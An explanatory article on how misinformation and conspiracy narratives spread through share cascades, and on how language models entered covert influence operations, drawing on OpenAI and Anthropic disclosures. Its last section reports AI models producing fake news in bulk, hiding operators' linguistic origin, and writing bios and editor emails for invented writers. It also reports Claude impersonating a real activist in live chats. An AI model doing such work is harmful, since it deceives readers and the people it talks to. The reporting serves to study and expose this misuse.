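# AI-Generated Text in the Spread of Misinformation and Conspiracy Theories

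## Cascades, seeds and the four places where a model can enter

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the people who share it. It spreads online when someone posts a story, some of the people who see it repost it, and their own readers may do the same. Network scientists, who study how things spread between connected people, computers or organisations, describe this process with a small set of measurements and equations. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write fluent text on any subject at very little cost. They can also run social media accounts, answer questions using web search results, and produce text that later models learn from. Whether any of this makes false stories spread further depends on which part of the process it changes.

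### Misinformation, conspiracy narratives and language models

Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of unreliable news stories, points out that the same narrative can count as disinformation when a state spreads it and as misinformation when ordinary users do. Some researchers use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, as in *Combating Disinformation in a Social Media Age* (2020). The broader sense is more practical for measuring spread, because a record of who reposted what doesn't show whether they meant to deceive.

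A conspiracy narrative attributes events to a powerful group's secret plan and links many separate claims into one story. *Trend of Narratives in the Age of Misinformation* (2015) gives the example of a blogger who claimed in 2011 that global warming was a fraud aimed at diminishing liberty and democratic tradition. A reader who accepts this must also hold certain beliefs about the temperature record and the people who keep it, and rebutting one claim does not rebut the others. Real conspiracies occur, so a story is not false just because it takes this form.

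A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict the next word or word fragment. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. Predicting the next word does not require telling true from false, so a model can repeat a false claim that was frequent in its training documents. It can also produce a plausible falsehood that nobody wrote before, which researchers call a hallucination. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks something and base the answer on the pages they find. A false claim can therefore get into a chatbot's answers slowly, through training, or as soon as a search engine lists a page that contains it.

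### The anatomy of a cascade

A network consists of nodes and edges. A node is anything that receives content and passes it on, such as a person, an account or a website. An edge is a connection along which content passes, such as from an account to one of its followers. A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post, called the seed.

Suppose Ana posts a false story that the town's tap water is poisoned. Ben and Carla follow her and repost it. Dev and Ella see it on Ben's page and repost it too. Nobody reposts it from Carla, Dev or Ella, so the cascade ends. Its size is five posts (some researchers leave out the seed and count four). Its depth is two, because the posts farthest from Ana are two steps away. Its breadth, the largest number of posts in any one generation, is also two. Its speed is measured by how long it takes to reach a given size. If Ella was the last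 to repost, six hours after Ana's post, the cascade took six hours to reach a size of five.

Two cascades of equal size can have very different shapes, which researchers often describe by their structural virality, the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree. Ana's cascade has ten pairs. Ana and Ben are one step apart, Carla and Dev are three (up to Ana, down to Ben, down to Dev), and the ten distances add up to 18, so the structural virality is 1.8. If all four people had reposted directly from Ana, the tree would be a star and the average would be 1.6. If each had reposted from the one before, the tree would be a chain and the average would be 2.0. The range is narrow with five posts, but with 200 a star scores 1.99 and a chain scores 67, so the measure distinguishes a story that one popular account broadcast from one that passed from person to person.

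Structural virality weights all pairs equally and ignores the seed's position, a weakness that *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) aims to correct. A chain of five has the same structural virality whether it starts at one end or grows both ways from the middle, although its depth is four in the first case and two in the second.

### How large a cascade grows

The reproduction number R is the average number of further shares that each share causes. Marketing writers call it the reproduction rate, and physicists call it the branching number. In Ana's cascade, five posts caused four further posts, so R was 0.8.

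Suppose that R is 0.8 for every post in a large network. One seed then causes 0.8 shares on average. Each of those causes another 0.8, which makes 0.64 in the second generation, then 0.512 in the third, and so on. The expected size S of the whole cascade, counting the seed, is the sum

S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives RS = R + R² + R³ + …, which is the same sum without its first term. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − RS = 1, and so

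S = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.8 the average cascade has five posts, like Ana's. If N people post the story independently and their audiences do not overlap, the expected total is N/(1 − R) posts. Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, recommended this arithmetic to advertisers. They argued that messages with an R above 1 are very hard to design, but that a company can buy a large seed. In their example, 10,000 people see an advertisement and R is 0.5. They pass it to 5,000 others, who pass it to 2,500, and so on, until the campaign has reached 20,000 people in total. A propagandist with many accounts can also start with a large seed.

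Total reach is proportional to the number of seeds, N, but it grows increasingly fast as R approaches the threshold. At R = 0.8, a thousand seeds yield 5,000 posts and two thousand yield 10,000. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 also doubles the total, because each seed then leads to ten posts instead of five, even though people share only one eighth more often. Making a text slightly more shareable adds far more reach to a story already close to the threshold than to one that hardly anyone passes on. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the average cascade from 1.11 posts to 1.25, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the average from 10 posts to 20.

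At R = 1 each generation is, on average, as large as the last. Every cascade still dies out eventually, but the average size is infinite. Above 1 the sum grows without limit and the formula no longer applies. With R = 1.5 the tenth generation has an average of about 58 posts per seed, and the twentieth more than 3,300. Growth stops when so few people are left who haven't seen the story that R falls below 1. A single seed may fail even when R starts above 1. If the number of shares that each post causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, 42% of seeds die out at R = 1.5. With five seeds the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. Extra seeds therefore increase reach when R is below 1, but above 1 they mostly make it more likely that the story takes off.

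These are averages, and individual cascades vary widely in size. Under the same Poisson assumption, 45% of seeds at R = 0.8 get no shares, and a minority of larger cascades raises the average.

*Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) gives the seed its own distribution of shares, because the person who starts a cascade differs from the people who share it later. Later sharers must first receive the story, which is more likely for people who follow many accounts. If the seed causes R₀ shares on average and every later post causes R, each of the seed's shares starts a subtree of expected size 1/(1 − R), so the expected size of the cascade is 1 + R₀/(1 − R). With R = 0.8 again, a new account with almost no followers might have an R₀ of 0.02 and start cascades that average 1.1 posts, while an account with an R₀ of 20 could post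 the same text and average 101.

A constant R is a simplification. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in a longer paper with the same title as the advertising article, write the sum with a separate R for each step, then set all the R values equal for convenience. Luo, Hu and Sun (2026) add in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* that one piece of information can amplify or inhibit another circulating at the same time.

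Inhibition matters a good deal when text is easy to produce. In Gleeson and colleagues' limited attention model, the chance that a user shares a given message falls in proportion to the number of accounts the user follows, since more accounts mean more messages competing for the same attention. *The Physics of News, Rumors, and Opinions* (Caldarelli, Artime and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes people and machines competing for attention. If extra posts crowd readers' feeds, R may fall as N rises. For example, doubling the seeds from 1,000 to 2,000 while R falls from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves the total unchanged at 5,000.

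### Simple and complex contagion

In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to pass something on, as with a cold. The example so far has been simple contagion, because Ben could share the post after seeing it only from Ana. In complex contagion, a person adopts something only after encountering it from several sources. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, say that protests, technologies and social norms can spread this way, and that both kinds of contagion may occur at once.

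If everyone in Ana's town needs to hear the story from two people before repeating it, nobody repeats her post, because Ben and Carla have each heard it only once. If a second person with the same followers had also posted it, both might have repeated it. The rule N/(1 − R) fails here because each seed's effect depends on whether other seeds reach the same people. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues report that the branching model explains simple contagion better than complex contagion.

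The volume of posts matters more for a person who waits for confirmation from a second account than it does in simple contagion. If someone follows 100 accounts, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting a certain claim this week, the chance of seeing the claim from at least one account is 9.5%, and from at least two it is 0.46%. Doubling each account's chance to two in a thousand roughly doubles the first figure, to 18%, but nearly quadruples the second, to 1.7%.

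The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent. Readers usually cannot check this and have to go by appearances, so ten accounts run by one operator can look like ten separate sources.

### Where a language model can enter

Generated text could alter the spread of a false story by raising the number of seeds, raising R, changing who does the seeding, or inflating the apparent number of independent sources. Which of these effects it has depends on where the model enters.

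**The writer.** A propagandist asks a model for articles or posts and publishes them through accounts and websites that people run. The model stays outside the network, and the cascade looks as it would if a person had written the text. The obvious change is that N rises, because each additional post costs less. R could rise as well. Pan, Wang and colleagues conjecture in a perspective article, *Complexity of social media in the era of generative AI* (2024), that content a model tailors to a user's interests will, on average, be more likely to be shared. It could also be shared less if readers find it bland. A model can also word one claim in a hundred ways, so a reader may take the copies for separate reports.

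A model can enter at **the account**, where software connects it directly to a social media platform and it posts, replies and reshares without a person approving each message. Kertész and colleagues describe such agents as both transmission nodes and content producers. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* discusses how the human operator may still set the aim and leave only the execution to the model. Pan and colleagues point out that these accounts need not keep human hours, can form more varied connections than a person would, and might become new superspreaders, the few accounts that do much of the sharing of false content.

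A new account starts with few followers and therefore a low R₀, which limits its effect as a seed. Its reshares add to the measured R, but if 900 of the 1,000 posts in a cascade come from automated accounts, at most 100 people were persuaded to share. Under complex contagion, the larger effect may come from a group of accounts with one operator that gives the impression of a consensus. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates the extreme case, a network without people. Each node is a language model agent, and the agents share social media posts in rounds until a round produces no new sharers. Each decision is a new query to the model, with no memory of the agent's earlier choices.

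**The chatbot that relays web content.** A person asks a question, retrieval brings up a page with a false claim, and the chatbot repeats the claim in its answer. Cascade data don't include this exchange because it is private and produces no reposts to count. In network terms, the chatbot is a node with an enormous number of outgoing edges, each used by one person at a time. It changes who does the seeding, because an obscure website with an R₀ near zero gains an outlet that people consult of their own accord. It can also raise N. If 100,000 answers contain the claim and one user in a thousand posts it somewhere, that makes 100 new seeds and, at R = 0.8, about 500 posts in total, none of which links back to the original page. A user who has already seen the claim on social media may also count the chatbot as a second, independent source, although both may go back to the same page.

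**The source of training data.** Text that a model writes can end up on the web, where developers collect text to train later models. Kertész and colleagues describe a loop in which generative models learn from human archives and produce new material that feeds into future training collections. The loop is slow because a developer must first train and release a new model. If a false claim survives that step, the later model may state it as a writer, as an account or as a chatbot, without a propagandist's request or a web search. The number of seeds then rises outside any operator's control. The apparent number of independent sources could rise too, because several companies may train on the same pages, and a user who compares two chatbots' answers would find that they agree.

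## How conspiracy narratives spread among people

Most large measurements of cascades date from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They record how people, sometimes helped by simple automated accounts, spread stories that other people wrote, so they give a baseline for judging what generated text might change.

### Science and conspiracy pages on Facebook

Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues (2015), in *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation*, collected posts from 2010 to 2014 from 67 public Italian Facebook pages, some publishing science news and the others conspiracy theories. Groups that debunk conspiracy theories helped choose the pages. The researchers built a tree of shares for each post. For comparison, they did the same for two "troll" pages, which publish absurd parodies of conspiracy theories.

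The largest science cascade had 952 sharers, the largest conspiracy cascade 2,422 and the largest troll cascade 3,945. None was more than five steps deep. These maxima are a poor guide to the typical cascade, because a larger collection of posts will usually have a larger maximum. In the Italian data that Zollo and Quattrociocchi (2017) review in *Misinformation spreading on Facebook*, 39 conspiracy pages published 208,591 posts, while 34 science pages published 62,705. Del Vicario and colleagues also fitted a power law to each group, in which the frequency of cascades of size s is proportional to s^(−α), and estimated α at 2.21 for science and 2.47 for conspiracy. On those fits, cascades above 1,000 shares are about 16 times rarer than cascades above 100 for science pages, and about 30 times rarer for conspiracy pages. If anything, then, a greater share of large cascades were very large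 for science than for conspiracy.

Science and conspiracy cascades had similar lifetimes. About 40% of each ended within five hours, though 27% of science cascades lasted more than a day, compared with 18% of conspiracy cascades. Larger conspiracy cascades lasted longer, while the lifetime of science cascades peaked at about 200 shares and varied widely above that. The conspiracy pattern arises partly because each extra share is another chance of a late one, but that would apply to science posts too. Del Vicario and colleagues conclude that people take up conspiracy stories more slowly and that a longer lifetime is associated with wider interest.

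The researchers gave each user a score σ = 2ϱ − 1, where ϱ is the fraction of the user's likes that went to conspiracy posts. A user who liked only conspiracy posts scores 1, and one who liked only science posts scores −1. Wherever one user shared a post from another, the researchers multiplied the two scores, so the product is positive when both users lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The average product over a whole cascade never fell below zero and was seldom close to it, so stories moved almost entirely between like-minded people. However, the largest conspiracy cascades averaged only about 0.25, the product for two users who each gave three quarters of their likes to conspiracy posts, while the largest science cascades averaged 0.5 to 0.8. The most widely shared conspiracy stories seem to have spread through people who also read other things.

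Zollo and Quattrociocchi report the same sorting in friendships. On both sides, users who gave nearly all their likes to one side shared that leaning with at least three quarters of their friends, and the fraction was higher for more active users. This doesn't show that friends converted one another, because people also choose friends and pages that suit them.

Like-minded neighbours can raise a story's reproduction number R, the average number of further shares each share causes, without any change in the story. In Del Vicario and colleagues' model, each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, each story has a position on the same scale, and a user shares the story if the two differ by no more than δ. The chance of sharing is then about 2δ, so R is about 2δz for a user with z neighbours. The researchers set z at 8 and varied δ from 0.01 to 0.05, which puts R between 0.16 and 0.8. If a fraction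 q of the neighbours belongs to the other camp and never shares, R falls to (1 − q) × 2δz. At δ = 0.05, R is 0.8 when all the neighbours are allies. If only half are, R falls to 0.4 and the average cascade shrinks from 5 posts to 1.7.

People who invent conspiracy narratives need not believe them. One Italian troll page made up a law, proposed by a Senator Cirenga, that gave politicians a fund of 134 billion to help them find work after losing an election. The senator did not exist, and the post reported more votes than could have been cast. It still drew about 35,000 shares in less than a month, and Zollo and Quattrociocchi write that protesters across Italy went on using it as an argument.

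Neither Facebook study checked whether individual stories were true. Science and conspiracy pages can both publish true and false stories, and they also differ in topic and style. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) raised this objection to the work of Del Vicario and colleagues in *The spread of true and false news online*, and compared true stories with false ones instead.

### True and false stories on Twitter

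They started from the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed with one another on 95 to 98% of stories. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of the organisations' sites, traced each reply back to the original tweet, and collected all its retweets. This gave about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people posted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times. The cascades covered about 2,400 separate stories, according to Science News.

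False stories spread farther and faster on Twitter than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten retweets. Political falsehoods spread farthest. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers, followed fewer people and had joined Twitter more recently than those that spread true ones, so large audiences don't explain the difference. After adjusting for such differences between the original posters, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a falsehood was 70% more likely to be retweeted.

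They did not estimate R, but the branching formula illustrates how much such a difference could matter. If a true story has an R of 0.5 and a false one gets 70% more shares from the same audience, the false story has an R of 0.85, and its average cascade is 6.7 posts, compared with 2 for the true story.

These results concern single cascades, but a story's total reach also depends on how many people post it independently. A greater fraction of true stories than false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. An earlier Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues, covering about 4,000 rumours, found more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues consider that result inconclusive because the sample was small and mostly predates the rise of false news after 2013. It is still compatible with their findings, because more people can post a true story independently even if each share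 leads to fewer reshares.

Vosoughi and colleagues proposed that people prefer to pass on falsehoods because of their novelty. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of the rumours each user had retweeted with those of a sample of tweets the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the sampled tweets than true ones did, and replies to them contained more words of surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the retweets. If it did, rewording a familiar claim a hundred times would do little to spread it further, because the topic would stay the same.

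Automated accounts could have explained why false news spread more than true news, so the researchers used a bot-detection program to remove every account it classified as automated and reran the analysis. False news still spread farther, faster and deeper. The conclusions also held when they put the bots back, when they deleted every cascade a bot had started, including people's retweets, and when they used a second detection program or different cut-off scores. Bots sped up the spread of true and false stories about equally.

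This test shows that bots did not create the gap between the spread of true and false news, but it is often wrongly cited as proof that bots hardly matter. If bots had doubled the size of every cascade, false news would have kept its lead, and twice as many people would have shared it. The bots also came from the years before 2018, when few could hold a conversation or write a new post on demand.

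### Comparing cascades of equal size

A cascade with 1,000 posts will usually be deeper and broader than one with ten, whatever it is about. False news might therefore travel "deeper" and "more broadly" only because its cascades are larger. Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this on the same Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*.

Orozco Camacho explains the procedure in a slide presentation of the same title. For each true cascade, the researchers randomly selected a false cascade of the same size. They excluded cascades without a match, then compared the depth, breadth, structural virality and speed of the matched groups.

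A hypothetical example shows how matching cascades by size can remove a difference in depth. Suppose that small cascades of 10 posts have an average depth of 2 and large cascades of 100 posts have an average depth of 5, whether the story is true or false. Of 100 true cascades, 90 are small and 10 are large. Of 1,000 false cascades, 500 are small and 500 are large. The average depth is then 2.3 for the true cascades and 3.5 for the false ones. If we match the true cascades with 90 small and 10 large false ones, the average depth of both groups is 2.3.

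In the real data, too, false cascades were larger, but true and false cascades of the same size showed no significant difference in structure. The method can detect such differences where they exist. When the researchers applied it to cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, structural differences remained after matching by size.

A theoretical result explains why a change in R alone would leave this pattern. Suppose again that the number of shares each post causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. The chance of exactly k shares is e^(−R) R^k / k!. A particular tree of s posts contains one such factor for each post, and the shares add up to s − 1, because every post except the seed is a share of another. Multiplying the factors gives

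P(tree) = e^(−sR) × R^(s−1) / (k₁! × k₂! × … × k_s!)

R appears only in the factor e^(−sR) × R^(s−1), which is the same for every tree of s posts, so the relative chance of each shape among trees of that size depends only on the factorials. Of all four-post cascades, 37.5% are chains and 6.25% are stars, whether R is 0.2 or 0.9. A higher R makes large cascades more common but doesn't change the proportions of shapes among cascades of a given size.

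Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* makes the same point with the standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. A cascade of four people always takes three infections and four recoveries. The reproduction number changes how likely these events are, but not who infects whom. Cascades of equal size have matching shapes only if they come from the same kind of process, and Juul's simulations show that two different models of contagion can produce different shapes at the same size.

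Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in infectiousness (R). However, they compared true and false cascades of similar size, and according to Science News, no true story spread to more than about 1,600 people. The comparison therefore left out the false cascades that reached tens of thousands. The evidence for a common mechanism comes from small and medium-sized cascades, and the largest falsehoods could still have spread differently.

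In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that limiting accounts with huge followings, or warning readers about stories that have passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news alike. Asking people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it could lower the R (reproduction number) of false news in particular. By the same reasoning, if a language model makes falsehoods more shareable and changes nothing else, their cascades will be larger, but the shape of those cascades will not identify them as false.

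### A few superspreaders or a broad crowd?

The calculations so far treat sharers as interchangeable, but a small share of accounts spreads most of the fake news. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Grinberg and colleagues (2019) that 0.1% of Twitter accounts were behind 80% of the fake news during the 2016 US election. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched US voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and location to study real voters. Of the 664,391 people in their panel, 2,107 (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. These people seem to have done it by hand, through persistent retweeting.

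To find the accounts whose posts get reshared, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) ranked accounts by h-index, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of scientists. An account with an h-index of 10 has written at least ten posts that each drew at least ten retweets, so a single widely shared post barely raises the score. The top accounts included political pundits with large followings, unreliable news outlets and influencers.

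Kramer and colleagues applied the index to conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They started with users who had posted the hashtags #coronahoax or #virushoax between February and May 2020. From those users' tweet histories, they extracted 261,371 retweets of 7,043 authors, each of whom had endorsed a conspiracy theory at least once. They then calculated the share of conspiracy-related tweets that would disappear if a platform suspended the highest-ranked authors. Removing the top seven, 0.1% of the total, eliminated 12.35% of these tweets. The best possible choice of seven would have eliminated 13.43%.

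In the same data, a detection program classified 918 of the authors, or 13%, as automated, and they accounted for 35,109 conspiracy-related tweets. If that figure comes from the same set of retweets, the bots' share was also about 13%, in proportion to their number, and seven people had nearly as much effect as the 918 bots.

| | Human superspreaders | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level (US school grade) | 9.0 | 8.1 |
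| Tweets with words in capitals | 0.08% | 2.33% |
| Average toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Right-leaning, judged by hashtags | 57% | 39% |
| Left-leaning, judged by hashtags | 29% | 3% |

The bots also used hashtags and mentions more than twice as often as the human superspreaders, and nearly three times as many emojis. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the superspreaders' longer and more complex posts signal authority, but this is a guess about motive based on only seven people. Some of the contrast may also come from the bot detection program, which uses language as one of its criteria. The bots date from 2020, and a language model could easily fix their clumsy style, though a large and loyal readership is much harder to obtain.

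The pattern on Reddit is rather different. The forums r/conspiracy and r/science together contain more than 1.4 million posts and 18 million comments up to October 2018. Each post and its comments form a tree, which researchers can measure like a cascade of reshares. Nearly 60% of science posts received no comments, compared with 29% of conspiracy posts, and conspiracy discussions more often went beyond five levels of reply. But discussions with over 1,000 entries were more common in r/science (0.264%) than in r/conspiracy (0.035%).

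Conspiracy discussions also depended less on a few central users than science discussions did, which seems to contradict the studies of superspreaders. When users who had replied to each other were linked in a network and the best-connected were removed one by one, the science network broke into fragments sooner.

Much of the contradiction arises because the studies count different things. If one author writes 100 stories and each is shared by ten different people who share nothing else, counting authors would show a single source, while counting sharers would show 1,000 people who each shared one story. Kramer and colleagues counted authors, while the Reddit network consists of people talking to each other. Both Reddit networks had collapsed by the time 15% of users were gone, so r/conspiracy also relied on central figures, though less than r/science did.

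The voter panel is harder to reconcile with a broad crowd, because Baribi-Bartov and colleagues counted sharing itself and still found it extremely concentrated. Platform differences may explain some of this, since a prolific Twitter user can retweet hundreds of links a day to the same followers, whereas a Reddit discussion needs other people to reply. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that the two patterns coexist. It ranks accounts by how much they contributed to spreading unreliable news. Accounts whose original posts regularly went viral dominated the top of the ranking, while accounts that mainly reshared other people's posts were more common farther down.

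Both findings can therefore be true. A few accounts supply much of the material and give it a large first audience, and many others share and discuss it.

### How separate stories become one narrative

A conspiracy narrative consists of many claims that different people contribute over time, so tracking the spread of a single post doesn't capture all of it. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative frameworks* (Tangherlini et al., 2020) maps the story as a network. The nodes are the people, places, organisations and objects in the story, and the edges are the relations that writers assert between them, such as "owns", "met" or "covered up". Software extracts these from thousands of posts, merges different names for the same actor and combines the results into one network. Each post contains only a fragment of the story, and the whole may exist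 only in the combined network.

The researchers compared Pizzagate, the false claim in 2016 that leading Democrats ran a child-trafficking ring from a Washington pizzeria, with Bridgegate, a real conspiracy in 2013 in which associates of New Jersey's governor closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a local mayor. The Bridgegate network stayed within New Jersey politics, while the Pizzagate network linked areas that otherwise had little to do with each other, including party politics, restaurants and child abuse. Those links depended on how believers interpreted supposed coded messages in leaked emails. Without those interpretations, the network split into separate pieces.

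Tangherlini and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories typically join unrelated areas, and that a false theory may settle into its final form quickly while the account of a real plot grows slowly as facts emerge. They compared only two cases, which can't establish either point, but joining areas can help a theory spread. Suppose 1,000 people follow rumours about poisoned tap water, 1,000 follow rumours about a corrupt land deal, and 100 of these people follow both. A post claiming that the mayor poisoned the water to lower land prices would interest all 1,900. It would also make each rumour look like evidence for the other, so a reader who waits for a second source may think they have found one.

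Some of the bots that Kramer and colleagues studied used hashtags to link conspiracy theories crudely, putting a popular QAnon slogan next to less familiar conspiracy tags. A language model could also write an argument connecting the theories, although readers would still have to accept it.

### Gaps in the data

The Twitter comparison of true and false news covers only stories that a fact-checker had examined, and only cascades where someone had replied with a link to the fact-check. A falsehood that circulated only among people who believed it would probably draw no such reply, and the Facebook data suggest that conspiracy stories spread among people like this.

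Vosoughi and colleagues tried to measure the bias from fact-checkers' choice of stories by using a second sample. A program picked out possible rumours from 3 million English-language tweets from 2016, and three students judged which were true, discarding any that the fact-checking organisations had covered. The students agreed on 90% of the 13,240 cascades they examined. False stories again spread farther and faster than true ones, so fact-checkers' choices are unlikely to have produced the main result. The second sample was still limited to English, one platform and one election year.

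Measurements of depth are also uncertain because Twitter attributed every retweet to the original post, even when a user had found it through a friend's retweet. Researchers therefore have to infer who passed it to whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), this inference depends on many assumptions, and the room for error grows with the size of the cascade. Counting the posts in a cascade does not require this inference, which is another reason to trust the difference in size more than the differences in shape.

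The COVID-19 data also lack suspended accounts. Twitter had deleted many conspiracy accounts and posts before the tweets were collected, so Kramer and colleagues may have underestimated the influence of the deleted accounts.

Most of this evidence is now old. The Facebook posts end in 2014, the fact-checked cascades in 2017 and the Reddit discussions in 2018. Repeating the studies would be difficult because Facebook and Twitter have since closed or restricted the data services researchers relied on. Bluesky, a smaller network similar to Twitter, still publishes its activity openly. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, recorded 114 million actions there in eight weeks of early 2024. Its users leaned left, mostly linked to reliable sources and wrote more original posts than they reshared, so it is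 a poor substitute for the platforms studied earlier. Even with full access, more than nine in ten posts had no link, and Nogara and colleagues could rate the reliability of only 16% of the posts that did.

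## Language models in influence operations and how far those operations reached

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Operators have mostly used language models to write some of the text, while people choose the message and the outlet. Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read the operators' prompts, often before anything appears online. OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases involving its model, Claude.

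### What operators use the models for

Some operators use language models to prepare influence operations before any propaganda exists. Anthropic banned three accounts run from Iranian state propaganda institutions, whose operators had asked Claude for campaign plans, instruction manuals, databases of people to target and timetables for amplifying posts. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records and profiled voters in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude draft contracts that required a local radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, then asked it which employees to keep and which to fire.

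Operators usually supplied the political message themselves. An operator in the Central African Republic seems to have done most of the planning offline, and a Kenyan operator had already chosen topics, talking points and hashtags before using a language model.

The most obvious use of language models in influence operations is writing articles in bulk. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran about 70 invented news sites and filled them with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some of the articles and produced others by rewriting real journalists' work, in a fixed format that software could publish directly. The agency ordered versions of the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added politics to stories that had none. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda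 and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. A reader who came across two of them could easily have taken them for separate reports.

A single operator in Bangladesh fully automated the invention of news. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The intended viewers were rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Because many of them had limited literacy, other software turned the text into speech and video and scheduled the results on YouTube.

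Operators who work across borders also need translation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that targeted Africa and Britain. The operators gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked it to write a video script from it, then to translate the script into French, and finally to write a description and hashtags that search engines would favour. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each, apparently to use in another company's video generator. One caption had "ces" where French requires "ses". ChatGPT's translation did not contain this error, so OpenAI concluded that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

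Similar slips show how a good translator can help operators hide their origin. Russian operators promoted a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue to their origin from the social media posts it wrote for them. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website, one of which referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Svetofor is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, and hardly any German or English speaker would have used the Russian word.

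Short comments take even less effort to produce than articles. The Kenyan operator requested tweets in batches of exactly 50 that would look like spontaneous remarks by ordinary citizens, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns of this kind. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills, next to links to genuine news reports. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" mostly criticised American trade policy, but they also requested comments repeating the old conspiracy claim that Jewish capital manipulates public opinion. Much of what operators generate is ordinary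 political argument posted under false names, and only some of it promotes conspiracy theories.

LKM signed its articles with the names of journalists who did not exist. An operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, impersonated a real Iranian activist. It gave Claude about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told the model in Persian that it was now that man, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised they were not talking to him.

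The most careful editorial work came from an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines", which OpenAI made public on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operation offered opinion articles to real publications under the names of seven invented freelance writers, most of them supposedly American. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the steps. The operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to judge the text against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote a covering email to the editor. It also wrote a professional biography for one of the seven, "Michael Harrison", who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook that editors could find if they looked him up.

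A column by another of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check who Hoskins was. Mina points out that such articles deceived readers about who was making the arguments, which were not necessarily false.

The operators of "Dark Clark", a Russian operation that targeted Latin America, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. They did use it for some fake leaked documents and for scripts of audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI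 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that their attempt to save office work helped get them caught.

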